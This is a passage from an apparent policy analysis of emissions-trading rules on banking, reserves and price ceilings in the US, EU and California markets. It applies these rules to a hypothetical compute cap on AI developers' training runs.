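EPA also began to shrink the bank. MJB&A, a consultancy, reports that a 2021 rule converted allowances saved under an earlier programme into new ones, at a rate of 18 old allowances for each new one. Under EPA's 2023 Good Neighbor Plan, the agency would check the bank around 1 August each year from 2024. If the bank exceeded 21 per cent of the states' combined budgets, EPA would cut every account by the same proportion to bring it down to that level. From 2030 the limit would be 10.5 per cent.

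If the bank equalled 25 per cent of the budget, a firm with 1,000 saved allowances would keep 840 under the 21 per cent target and 420 under the stricter one. Flow control would have let the firm cover 700 tons, so the 21 per cent target is milder when the bank is only slightly too large. But if the bank grew to equal the whole budget, firms could add at most 21 per cent of the budget to one summer's emissions under the new rule, compared with 55 per cent under flow control.

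The Good Neighbor Plan also has a daily limit for large coal-fired units, at first only those already fitted with the most effective type of control. EPA would compare each day's emissions with a standard rate of 0.14 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel and add up the excess over the summer. The first 50 tons of excess would require no extra allowances, but each ton beyond that would require three allowances instead of one. A unit with 80 tons of excess would therefore need 60 extra allowances. Unlike flow control, this ties the penalty to emissions on individual days.

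If a state exceeds its assurance level, a unit that shares responsibility for the excess and already has emission controls must also keep its emission rate close to its lowest past rate. Exceeding that limit may violate the Clean Air Act, no matter how many allowances the company holds.

The courts stopped most of the Good Neighbor Plan before it could show results. EPA's *Federal "Good Neighbor Plan" for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2023) suspended it for six states in July 2023, after judges had blocked the agency's rejection of those states' own plans. The Supreme Court halted enforcement against other challengers in June 2024, and that October EPA's second notice under the same title (2024) suspended the plan for sources in eleven more states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio and New York. One dispute was whether the plan still made sense with fewer states than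 the 23 it was written for. EPA replied that its conclusions about each state would have been the same. In February 2025, companies and trade groups asked a federal appeals court to review that reply, in Kinder Morgan's *Joint Petition for Review* (2025). By then the plan was suspended in at least 17 states. The older markets already had assurance levels, so those levels do not depend on the plan.

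### Banking and cheating in the laboratory

All these rules assume that the regulator knows how much each firm emits. *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tests what happens when the regulator has to rely on firms' own reports.

In each of the experiment's 16 sessions, eight Purdue University undergraduates played firms. Every round, each student had to account for 10 units of emissions by paying to avoid them or by holding permits, and the group had 32 permits. The students traded for three minutes and chose how much to cut. The computer then randomly raised or lowered each student's emissions by up to two units, as the weather might. After two more minutes of trading, the students reported their emissions. In half of the sessions, students could save unused permits for later rounds; in the rest, unused permits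 expired.

In the lenient group, the experimenters inspected 30 per cent of reports and fined students 60 experimental dollars for each unit they hid. Being caught once moved a student to the strict group, with a 50 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 150 a unit, until an inspection found the student honest. The expected fine in the lenient group was 0.3 × 60 = 18 for each hidden unit, while permits usually cost around 90, so cheating was profitable. In the strict group, students did better to report honestly and return to the lenient group.

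Banking made prices much steadier. After random changes that affected each student independently, the average price moved by about 6 experimental dollars with banking and 18 without. After changes that pushed all the students in the same direction, as a heatwave would push power companies, the average price moved by 11 with banking and 28 without. Students who had saved permits could use them when they had bad luck, and those with spare permits didn't have to sell them off before they expired.

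Banking also led to more cheating, lowering the probability that a student complied by 11 percentage points. Average emissions exceeded the 32-unit cap in all eight sessions with banking but in only four of the eight without. Legally saved permits can't have pushed the average above the cap, since each one came out of an earlier round's 32. But more cheating explains only part of the difference between the two groups, because some permits expired unused in the sessions without banking and offset the cheating there.

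Cason and Gangadharan find the result puzzling, because a student who under-reported could sell the spare permit at once, with or without banking. They suggest that cheating looked more rewarding when the student could also keep the permit for later. They propose testing whether the north-eastern two-for-one rule would make cheating less attractive.

The experiment can't show how often AI companies would cheat, because its subjects were students playing for about $26 each and enforcement was deliberately weak. But the mechanism carries over easily to compute. If Alder hid 1 unit of compute use a year and banked the allowances it saved, it would have 5 extra units of allowances after five years, all apparently legitimate. Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011) cite theoretical work finding that, when firms can bank permits, a heavier fine for holding too few does little to deter cheating, and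 that the penalty for a false report matters more. A compute regulator that allowed banking would therefore need to check developers' reports in years when they appeared to use very little, as well as in the year of a large run.

### Flow control and a determined developer

Suppose Alder and Birch each receive 10 units of allowances a year, so the annual budget is 20, and Alder has saved 10 units over two years while Birch has saved none. The bank is far above the threshold of 2 units, so Alder can use only 2 of its saved units at full value and the other 8 at half value. Its savings therefore cover 6 units, and its largest run without buying or borrowing falls from 20 units to 16. At the recent fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute, growing from 16 units to 20 takes less than two months.

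Alder could replace the 4 units by buying them from Birch. At $2 million per allowance and 10 allowances per unit, they would cost $80 million. If Alder's demand drove the price up tenfold, they would cost $800 million, still less than a tenth of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025. The Los Angeles power companies kept buying credits at 25 times the previous year's price because they earned so much from the electricity. A discount that only doubles the number of allowances needed would hardly stop a developer that expected one model to decide the race.

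Alder could also avoid the discount by trading, as the power companies could. It could sell its 10 old units to Birch, buy Birch's 10 new ones, and use 20 new units at full value on one run. Birch's old allowances would cover only 6 units, so it would want compensation for the difference. Flow control would still hold the two companies' combined use to 26 units instead of 30, but all of the reduction would fall on Birch. The rule limits the region's total, which was what mattered for smog drifting across state borders, but not the size of a single run, which matters for compute.

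A steeper discount would help only a little. At ten for one, Alder could cover 2.8 units with its savings and 10 with new allowances, enough for a run of 12.8 units. The two-for-one rule would also leave an incentive to wait. With threefold yearly progress in algorithms, saving an allowance for two years would yield a ninefold gain before the discount and a 4.5-fold gain after it.

The later federal rules would limit Alder's largest run more tightly. The table shows the largest run possible under each of them, assuming that Alder puts all its allowances into the run and that each developer's assurance level is 21 per cent above its own allocation.

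| Rule | Alder's own allowances | With Birch's 10 new units as well |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited banking | 20 | 30 |
| Flow control | 16 | 26 |
| Bank cut to 21% of the budget | 14.2 | 24.2 |
| Assurance level for each developer | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| No banking | 10 | 20 |

Of these rules, only the assurance level does much to limit what Alder can do with purchased allowances, because it depends on how much compute Alder uses and not on where the allowances came from. With Birch's units included, it would hold Alder to a smaller run than a complete ban on banking would. Alder could still exceed 18.1 units if other developers had allowances to sell, but it would need three units of allowances for each further unit of compute. To prevent this, the regulator would need a limit that applies however many allowances a developer holds, like the one that federal rules would place on individual power stations.

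## The European carbon market and its stability reserve

Firms in the European Union's carbon market once held about two billion spare allowances, roughly a year's emissions, and never used them in a burst. The EU worried that this surplus kept the price too low for firms to invest in cleaner plants. Since 2019 it has used a market stability reserve to auction fewer allowances when the surplus is large. The reserve does not remove allowances that firms have already saved, so a similar reserve under a compute cap would barely shrink the largest training run a developer could make. It might even release extra allowances after the run.

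### The pilot phase, 2005 to 2007

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry, and now also covers airlines and ships. National governments gave away nearly all the allowances for the three-year pilot phase. Firms could carry allowances from one year to the next within that phase, but not into the next phase, which began in 2008.

Governments had no reliable emissions data when they decided how many allowances to issue. In spring 2006 the first verified figures showed that firms had emitted less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The price fell by half within weeks, from about €30 a tonne. By late 2007 an allowance to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cost a few cents, while one valid from 2008 cost more than €20.

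With banking, nobody would have sold a 2007 allowance for a few cents, because it would have been worth €20 a few months later. The ban on banking let the price collapse, but it also kept the pilot phase's surplus out of the next phase. That is another reason to delay banking under a compute cap, though compute allowances would then be nearly free for a period, and any developer with idle chips would have little reason not to use them.

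### How the surplus grew

Firms could save unused allowances from the second phase, which ran from 2008 to 2012, for later use. When the financial crisis cut industrial output, the price fell by more than half, but it stayed well above zero because spare allowances still had future value. Firms carried 1.75 billion allowances into 2013, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

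The Commission says the surplus built up after the crisis, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. The Commission's accounts suggest that the rule allowing international credits mattered at least as much. Instead of allowances, firms could hand in credits they had earned by paying for emission cuts in other countries. They used about 1.1 billion credits in the second phase, and each one left a firm with an allowance to save. With the same emissions and no credits, the bank of saved allowances would have been only about 650 million. A compute regulator could repeat the mistake by accepting substitutes for allowances, such as credits for spending on safety research.

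The surplus passed two billion during 2013, partly because governments had begun selling the next phase's allowances early. In the EU's first response, governments held back 900 million allowances from the auctions of 2014 to 2016 and planned to sell them in 2019 and 2020. Firms knew the allowances would return to the market, so the delay gave them little reason to expect a lasting shortage. *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (Budín, 2026) notes that the price was still well below €10 in 2015, when the EU agreed to set up the reserve. The EU later put the 900 million allowances into the reserve instead of selling them.

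A bank of two billion allowances would have let European firms double their emissions for a year but, as with sulphur dioxide, they had nothing to gain by doing so. A power company can't sell twice as much electricity just because it has spare allowances. Many power companies were also holding allowances to cover electricity they had already sold for delivery in later years. Emissions in the sectors the market covers have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The European record therefore provides little evidence of how AI developers would use banked allowances.

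### How the reserve works

The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2026) describes the reserve's annual cycle. The Commission calculates how many allowances were in circulation at the end of the previous year. It adds the allowances issued since 2008 to the credits that firms have used, then subtracts all emissions since 2008, the allowances that holders have voluntarily cancelled, and those in the reserve. It publishes the result around the end of May, and the auctions change for twelve months from 1 September.

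| Surplus at the end of the year | Change to auctions over the 12 months from September |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Cut by 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Cut by the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Raised by 100 million from the reserve |

A 2023 reform introduced the band between 833 and 1,096 million allowances. Before then, the 24 per cent rate applied to any surplus above 833 million, so a surplus of 834 million would have cut auctions by about 200 million, while one of 832 million would not have cut them at all. Within the band, the cut is now the amount by which the surplus exceeds 833 million, so a surplus of 834 million cuts auctions by 1 million. At 1,096 million, both formulas give a cut of about 263 million.

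The EU puts the allowances it withholds into the reserve, and under the 2023 rules any above 400 million lose their validity. The Brussels Times reports that the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion in this way by the end of 2024, close to three years' emissions at the current rate. No firm had yet received any of these allowances, and the EU has never cancelled allowances in a firm's account to reduce the surplus.

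The reserve also has no effect on free allowances. Governments have auctioned slightly less than half of the allowances issued since 2013, and only that part of the supply can shrink when the bank is large.

### The calculation for 2025

The Commission's figures for the end of 2025 count everything from the start of 2013, with the earlier years summed up in the bank that firms brought with them:

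| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Banked from 2008–2012 | 1,750 |
| Given away free | 9,230 |
| Auctioned | 8,779 |
| Other allowances issued | 337 |
| International credits used | 497 |
| **Total supply** | **20,593** |
| Emissions, in tonnes | 19,569 |
| Voluntarily cancelled | 1 |
| **Surplus** | **1,023** |

The surplus is in the middle band, so the cut is the amount above 833 million:

1,023.5 − 833 = 190.5 million.

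Governments will auction 190.5 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, or almost 16 million fewer a month. A year earlier the surplus was 1,148 million allowances, and the reserve withdrew 24 per cent of it, or 275.5 million. Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) notes that the surplus had since dropped below a key threshold for the first time.

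Small errors in recorded emissions matter a great deal, because the surplus is the difference between two totals of about 20 billion. If true emissions since 2013 had been 1 per cent higher than the recorded figure, the surplus would have been 828 million and the auctions would not have shrunk. If they had been 1 per cent lower, the cut would have been 293 million. A power station can work out its emissions quite accurately from the fuel it burns, but a regulator that added up developers' compute figures for a decade could easily be wrong by more than 1 per cent.

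The calculation also takes a long time to affect auctions. An allowance that a firm decided to save in January 2025 first affected them in September 2026, twenty months later.

### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances and keep them in the reserve for later shortages. It presented this as a short-term response to high and volatile energy prices. The Council of the EU's *Marktstabilitätsreserve* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position in September. The Council and the European Parliament reached a compromise on 20 October. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that cancellation will continue, but that the threshold will rise from 400 million to 700 million allowances in the reserve.

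Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The Council's representative had already promised to accept the text, which takes effect on the third day after the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026, and the monthly instalments from the last two calculations should bring it to about 647 million by the end of the year. The EU would cancel about 247 million of these on 1 January 2027 under the old threshold, but none under the new one.

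In July, the Commission proposed a wider reform that would change the reserve's other rules from 2028. According to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), the EU would withhold 12 per cent of a large surplus instead of 24 per cent, and the upper threshold would fall from 1,096 million to 947 million allowances so that the two formulas would still give the same result at that threshold. BloombergNEF's *EU Carbon Market* (2025) had assumed that the rate would drop to 12 per cent in 2031, three years later than the Commission proposed.

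Releases would become gradual too. With a surplus between 300 and 400 million, the EU would release only the difference between the surplus and 400 million. From 2029 all the thresholds would fall by 4 per cent a year, because the market is shrinking. The Commission would also subtract about 173 million from the surplus to account for allowances that airlines used between 2012 and 2023 but the official count leaves out.

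These changes could have a large effect. Applied to the surplus at the end of 2025, the new rate and threshold would have reduced the cut in auctions from 190 million allowances to 123 million. With the airline adjustment, the surplus would have been about 850 million and the cut only 17 million.

In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) welcome the gradual releases, the falling thresholds and the airline adjustment, but object to the weaker withdrawals and the other parts of the reform that raise supply. By their estimate, about 7.3 billion allowances could be available for 2031 to 2040, while covering emissions would take 5.4 billion if the EU stays on course for its 2040 climate target. In their model, the surplus stays above 600 million throughout and reaches about 120 per cent of that year's cap by 2040. They wrote before the October deal and assumed that cancellation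 would end, so the true excess should be somewhat smaller. The Commission defends the lower withdrawal rate as part of its relief for industry, because it would keep more allowances in the market for longer.

The July proposal is not yet law. On 7 December 2026 Eunews' *Primo via libera dal Parlamento alla revisione dell'ETS* (2026) reported that the proposal had passed a first vote in Parliament, with a deal between the centre-right, the Socialists, the Greens and the Left. Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) shows that it could still fail. EU leaders want a final agreement by the end of March 2027.

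### Cuts that raise emissions

Before the EU began cancelling allowances, economists had a standard objection to national climate policies in sectors covered by the carbon market. If Germany closed a coal-fired power station, the owner would sell the allowances it no longer needed to other firms, and total emissions would stay at the cap. Economists called this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

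Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, argued that cancelling allowances temporarily lets a plant closure reduce total emissions. Suppose a closure leaves 100 allowances unused when the surplus is large. The EU then withholds 24 more allowances the next year, then 24 per cent of the remaining 76, and so on. After five years it has withheld about 75. If it cancels those, the closure has cut total emissions by about 75 tonnes. Once the surplus falls below the threshold, the EU stops withholding allowances, and later closures again free allowances for other firms to use.

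The 2023 rules make the effect stronger in the middle band, where each extra spare allowance cuts the number auctioned by one. The October deal may make the effect less permanent, because when the reserve has room for 700 million allowances, one that the EU withholds in 2027 could return to the market in the 2030s.

In *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) found that a policy meant to cut emissions can increase the total. Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal-fired power stations in fifteen years. Firms expect allowances to be cheaper then, so they save fewer, today's price falls and firms emit more now. If they save 100 million fewer allowances and the surplus drops from 1,200 million to 1,100 million, the EU withholds 264 million instead of 288 million. That leaves 24 million more allowances for firms to use,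 and the gap grows in later years. When the power stations close, the EU may no longer be withholding any allowances, in which case other firms use the ones that the closures free.

The size of this effect depends on how far ahead firms look. *Emissions trading with rolling horizons* (Quemin and Trotignon, 2021) found that a model in which firms plan only some years ahead fits the market's history better than one with perfect foresight. Such firms would mostly ignore a closure fifteen years away. A government can avoid the problem by cancelling allowances of its own when it closes a power station, but governments have hardly used this remedy. Germany has done so, but according to the Commission's accounts it kept only 514,000 allowances out of the auctions, less than 0.3 per cent of what the reserve will withhold this year.

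Supporters of the reserve have the stronger argument on total emissions so far, because firms could otherwise have used the 3.2 billion cancelled allowances. The effect on prices is harder to isolate. The price rose from under €10 to about €25 in the two years after the EU strengthened the reserve in 2018, and it recovered from the pandemic within months in 2020, whereas it had stayed low for years after the financial crisis. But the 2018 reform also made the cap fall faster, and Bocklet, Hintermayer and colleagues (2019) concluded in *The reformed EU ETS* that this mattered more for prices than cancellation did.

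### Watching the bank or watching the price

A large bank can mean that allowances are plentiful or that firms expect a shortage. If firms save because they expect a much tighter cap, the price rises and the bank grows. The EU's rule then reduces the number of allowances auctioned, which pushes the price up further. In 2022, for example, when allowances cost about €80, the EU was still withholding hundreds of millions of them because the surplus was above the threshold.

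In *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices*, Holt and Shobe (2016) compared the two kinds of rule in a laboratory experiment. Participants played firms that bought allowances at auction and could bank them, while the cap tightened and demand for the firms' products varied at random. Some groups had no stabiliser, some had a rule like the EU's, based on how many allowances firms have banked, and some had a price collar, which sets a minimum and a maximum price. The collar steadied prices and helped the market produce more of the possible gains from trade. The rule based on banked allowances did not steady prices, and it produced smaller gains from trade than the collar.

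That is a good reason to prefer price rules in a carbon market, where an unstable price discourages investment, but it has little bearing on very large training runs. A price collar would not stop a developer from saving allowances, and the developer could buy more at the ceiling price.

### A reserve for compute

Suppose the regulator auctions the 20 units of compute that Alder and Birch used to receive free each year, and each developer normally buys 10. Alder has saved 10 units and Birch none. When the EU's reserve began in 2019, the annual cap was about 2.25 times the 833 million allowance threshold, so the equivalent threshold here is about 9 units. The 10 saved units exceed it by 1, so the regulator auctions 19 units instead of 20.

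If the two developers share the loss, Alder can buy 9.5 units and make a run of 19.5, compared with 20 under unlimited banking and 16 under the two-for-one rule. Alder could also outbid Birch and buy its usual 10. Birch would then get 9 units, a tenth less than usual, because Alder had been saving.

The European timetable would make the reserve even weaker. The regulator would count Alder's savings on 31 December but wait until September to shrink the auctions. Alder could start a 90-day run on 1 January and have its model by April. By the following December its savings would be gone, and the bank would be below the lower threshold of about 4 units. The regulator would then release about 1 extra unit from the reserve, making more compute available in response to a very large run.

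Smaller auctions reduce the bank of saved allowances over time, because firms that can't buy enough new allowances use their old ones. In Europe the surplus fell from about 1.65 billion allowances at the end of 2018 to 1.02 billion at the end of 2025. In a compute market, however, a developer saving for one large run would be the last to use its savings on ordinary work. Other developers would run down their savings first, leaving that developer with a larger share of what remained.

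Gerlagh and colleagues' paradox could also appear in a compute market. If the regulator announced a per-run limit that would start in two years, saved allowances would lose much of their value to a developer planning a run above that limit. The developer would use or sell them sooner, the bank would shrink, and the regulator would withhold fewer allowances, so total compute would rise. The smaller bank would partly offset this harm if the danger comes from saved allowances, but developers might shrink the bank by doing their largest runs just before the limit began.

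Thresholds that the law sets as fixed numbers would soon be out of date. This has happened even in Europe, where the cap falls modestly each year. Graichen and colleagues calculate that the cap was more than twice the upper threshold in 2019. Under the July proposal, the cap would be only about 10 per cent above the threshold in 2030 and about 40 per cent below it in 2040, even though the threshold would also fall by 4 per cent a year.

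A fixed threshold would become outdated much faster in a compute market than in the carbon market. If the regulator let the cap triple every year, Alder and Birch's 9-unit threshold would shrink from 45 per cent of the cap in the first year to 5 per cent in the third, and ordinary year-end leftovers could trigger a cut. If it kept the cap at 20 units while algorithms improved threefold a year, the threshold would become too loose. Nine saved units in the third year would support as much effective compute as 81 in the first, so the threshold would have to fall to 1 unit to stay equally strict.

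Setting the threshold as a percentage of the cap, as the north-eastern states did, would solve the first problem. Solving the second requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ widely. Legislators would be far too slow to make the adjustment themselves. The changes the Commission proposed in July 2026 would begin in 2028, almost eighteen months later. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute would grow about tenfold in that time.

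A reserve would be more useful for correcting a cap that turned out too generous. If the regulator had overestimated demand, it could withhold and cancel allowances before anyone bought them, which would avoid a dispute over what developers already owned. To deal with the units in Alder's account, the regulator would have to cut the account, as the Good Neighbor Plan would have done, or limit in advance how many Alder could hold.

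## Price ceilings in California and the north-eastern United States

California promises to sell polluters as many extra carbon allowances as they need at $102.52 each, but an allowance cost $32.88 in November 2026, and no firm has yet had to pay the ceiling price. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern states, sells extra allowances only from a small reserve. Firms bought nearly all of the 2026 reserve at one auction in March, and by September allowances were trading at twice the price that triggers sales from the reserve. A ceiling like California's would be more dangerous for compute, because a rich developer could buy permission for a training run of almost any size. A small reserve would allow less extra compute, though a developer could buy allowances from it early and save them.

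### When to fix a price and when a quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a regulator that doesn't know firms' costs should limit a quantity or charge a price. If the regulator knew everything, the choice wouldn't matter, since it could find a price that led firms to the quantity it wanted. If it misjudges costs, whichever of the two it didn't fix will differ from what it expected.

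Suppose a regulator issues 200 allowances and expects them to trade at $2 million each, which is also the harm caused by using the last one. Each further allowance is worth $50,000 less to developers than the one before. Demand is then stronger than expected, making every allowance worth $1 million more. The cap holds use at 200, so the price rises to $3 million. If the regulator had charged a fee of $2 million per allowance instead, use would have risen to 220.

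If each further allowance also does $2 million of harm, the best total is 220 and the cap is too strict. But if each does $450,000 more harm than the one before, the best total is 202. The cap is then off by 2 allowances, which costs $1 million, while the fee is off by 18, which costs $81 million.

Weitzman's formula gives the general result. Write c for the slope of marginal cost (how fast the cost of giving up compute rises as the cap tightens), h for the slope of marginal harm, and σ² for the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

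σ² (c − h) / 2c².

A price is better than a quantity when c is larger than h, and worse when h is larger. With c = 0.05, h = 0.45 and an error of 1, all in millions of dollars, the formula gives −80, which is the difference between the two losses in the example.

Two of Weitzman's refinements favour a quantity limit over a price for compute. Uncertainty about the slope of marginal cost makes a price riskier, because the regulator can't tell how much firms will respond to it. A quantity limit also does better when costs and harm rise together. For example, a new training method could make large runs both more profitable and more dangerous, and under a fee developers would then use more compute just as the danger increased.

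Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a regulator can do better by combining tradable licences with a fee than by using either alone. Firms trade licences, pay a fee for any pollution their licences don't cover, and receive a smaller payment for each licence they leave unused. The fee acts as a price ceiling and the payment as a price floor. Suppose h equals c in the example, so that Weitzman's formula gives a tie. The best total is 210, and the cap falls short of it by 10 while the fee exceeds it by 10. A cap with a ceiling of $2.5 million produces exactly 210. With several classes of licence at rising prices, the regulator can follow the whole curve of marginal harm.

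### A threshold in an unknown place

If compute did little harm up to some level and catastrophic harm beyond it, the marginal harm curve would be almost vertical at that level. Weitzman's examples of such thresholds include the pollution level that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an attack. Weitzman writes that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such cases.

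That conclusion is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the regulator thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 200 and 400 allowances. Each extra allowance in that range then adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, each extra allowance adds $500 million of expected harm. Expected marginal harm is constant over that range, so by Weitzman's rule the regulator should set a price.

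But the right price would be $500 million, which is 250 times the $2 million that developers were expected to pay. Hardly anyone would buy at that price, so the total would stay close to 200. A ceiling of $1 million would be right only if the catastrophe cost $200 million, less than the damage from many hurricanes. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore justifies allowing some extra compute at a very high price, but not setting a low ceiling.

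In Weitzman's model, the regulator sets its policy once. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2020), the government can revise its policy and firms can move allowances between periods. Suppose the compute use permitted by each allowance does $2 million of harm, and a slump cuts the allowance's price to $1 million. If firms trust the regulator to shrink next year's cap until the price returns to $2 million, they will save allowances now, which pushes today's price towards $2 million before the regulator acts. Pizer and Prest show that a well-run sequence of updates can reach the best possible outcome in every period, while a fixed price stays wrong until the government changes it.

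This is a serious argument for banking, but it depends on firms predicting the updates correctly and on the government choosing them well. With compute, the correction could also come too late, after a developer had used its banked allowances on a dangerous model.

### California's floor, reserve and ceiling

California's market opened in 2013, and Québec joined it a year later. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs the state's side. The two governments hold joint auctions with a price floor. The floor is the higher of their two minimum prices after currency conversion, according to the August notice from Québec's Ministère de l'Environnement (2026). The market also has a two-part reserve and a hard price ceiling, both set above the floor.

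| | Price per allowance in 2026 | Allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Auction floor (February) | $27.94 | None sold for less |
| November auction | $32.88 | 49.4 million |
| First reserve tier | $65.31 | 66.8 million |
| Second reserve tier | $83.92 | 89.5 million |
| Ceiling | $102.52 | No limit |

CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) lists the reserve tiers. CARB offers a reserve sale every September, before firms' November deadline for handing in allowances. It also offers one in any other quarter that follows an auction price of at least $39.19. It cancels the sale if no qualified bidder applies (CARB, *Reserve Sale Information*). Only firms that must hand in allowances, or have chosen to, may buy. CARB's September 2026 notice (2026) excludes financial traders and individuals.

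If the reserve runs out, CARB sells extra units at the ceiling price, but only to firms that are short of allowances for the coming deadline. Buyers can't trade these units, and CARB must spend the money on emission cuts at least as large as the extra emissions. That works for carbon dioxide because a tonne saved elsewhere cancels a tonne emitted, but a compute regulator couldn't cancel the danger of one enormous model by paying other developers to train fewer small ones.

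The reserve holds about 156 million allowances, more than three times as many as the governments sold in November. The September notice offered the same quantities as the one from the previous December, as one would expect when firms could buy allowances at auction for half the first-tier price.

California's price floor has mattered far more than its ceiling. In February 2026, allowances sold at the minimum price and some went unsold (von Kaenel and Mulkern, 2026, *Prices sag in California’s latest carbon auction*). A climate group has called for a higher floor (Mulkern, 2026, *Dismal California carbon auction sparks call for higher permit prices*). In May, the price was still less than a dollar above the minimum (von Kaenel, 2026, *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote*).

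Part of the weakness came from doubt about the rules. In 2025 the legislature extended the market to 2045. In January 2026 CARB proposed regulations to carry out the extension, and ICAP expected these to affect the number of allowances from 2027. CARB's staff wanted to remove 118 million allowances from the 2027 to 2030 budgets to correct for revised emissions data, but critics complained that another part of the plan could put the same number back. CalMatters' *California's carbon market changed this year* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom also announced plans to link the market with Washington state's.

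The price had recovered to $32.48 by August. *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (Jones, 2026) attributes the recovery to the planned link and greater confidence. The November price was barely higher, according to the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026).

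When markets are linked, different price ceilings are harder to reconcile than different price floors. California and Québec can apply the higher of their two floors to a joint auction. If two countries linked their compute markets, firms in the country with the lower ceiling could cover their own use with cheap extra allowances and sell their ordinary ones abroad. The lower ceiling would tend to become the ceiling for both countries.

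### Limits on what one firm may buy and hold

California also limits how many allowances a firm can buy in an ordinary auction. A company that must hand in allowances may buy at most 25 per cent of those on offer, and a financial trader at most 4 per cent. In the November auction, these limits were about 12.3 million and 2 million allowances.

The holding limit applies all year, to a company and its close affiliates together:

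limit = 0.1 × 25 million + 0.025 × (annual budget − 25 million).

With a joint budget of about 300 million allowances, the holding limit is 9.4 million, or 3 per cent of the budget. That would be too few for a large refinery or utility, so CARB exempts allowances that a firm locks into a special account for its own compliance, up to an amount that depends on its recent emissions. The firm can't sell those allowances later, so it can't use them to corner the market.

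RGGI also limits each bidder to a quarter of the allowances in an auction, but it has no holding limit. It relies instead on a market monitor, Potomac Economics, that looks for signs of manipulation.

### The north-eastern states' empty reserve

RGGI started in 2009 and covers carbon dioxide from power stations. Since 2014 it has had a cost containment reserve, which acts as a soft price ceiling. If firms bid above a trigger price for more allowances than are on offer, the states add allowances from the reserve to the auction. Firms bought the whole reserve in 2014, 2015, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and part of it in 2021 and 2023.

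The trigger price for 2026 is $18.22. In December 2025 the exchange operator Xpansiv correctly predicted that the first auction of 2026 would use up the entire reserve (*RGGI Market Update*, 2025). At that auction, in March, firms bid for 3.3 times the 18.2 million allowances initially on offer, RGGI (2026) reported. The states added all 7.85 million allowances from the reserve, increasing supply by 43 per cent, but the price still reached $24.99. The 2025 reserve also ran out in March, and allowances sold for $22.25 that September, above that year's trigger price of $17.03, according to Potomac Economics' *Auction 69 Market Monitor Report* (2025).

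With the reserve gone, traders began guessing what the states would do. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026) reports that the price fell to $37 in May after RGGI announced that it was monitoring the market, then rose to about $45 once traders decided that the states had few ways to lower it. The June auction cleared at $35, a record according to *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* (Aton, 2026). RGGI then announced that the states would consider further measures. *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026) reports that the price was $37.65 in September, even though Virginia had rejoined the market and supplied another 1.15 million reserve allowances. The auction raised over $1 billion.

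Anyone who bought allowances in March could have sold them in September for 51 per cent more. Firms and investors with no emissions to cover bought 42 per cent of the allowances sold in March, and RGGI doesn't stop them from buying when the reserve is open. The states meant the reserve to help power stations in a shortage, but a good part of it may have gone to speculators.

### RGGI's rules from 2027

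The states have responded by enlarging the reserve. From 2027, RGGI's reserve will have two tiers of about 11.75 million allowances each, together equal to about a third of the 2027 cap of 69.8 million. The trigger prices will be $19.50 and $29.25, rising by 7 per cent a year. Both are below the September price, so firms may well empty both tiers early in the year.

That proportion will grow, because the cap falls every year while the reserve stays the same. By 2033 the cap will be about 18.6 million allowances, less than the 23.5 million in the reserve. By 2037 it will be about 9 million. The cap falls by 89 per cent between 2025 and 2037, but if firms buy the full reserve every year, the reduction is only 60 per cent. A compute regulator that set its reserve as a fixed quantity and then tightened the cap would face the same problem.

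RGGI has an emissions containment reserve for low prices. When an auction price falls below a trigger, $8.41 in 2026, the states withhold up to 7.28 million allowances. This is a soft floor, because the price can fall further once they have withheld the maximum. The states have never used it. There is also a much lower hard floor, $2.69 in 2026. From 2027, a single hard floor of $9 will replace both, and the states will remove unsold allowances from circulation.

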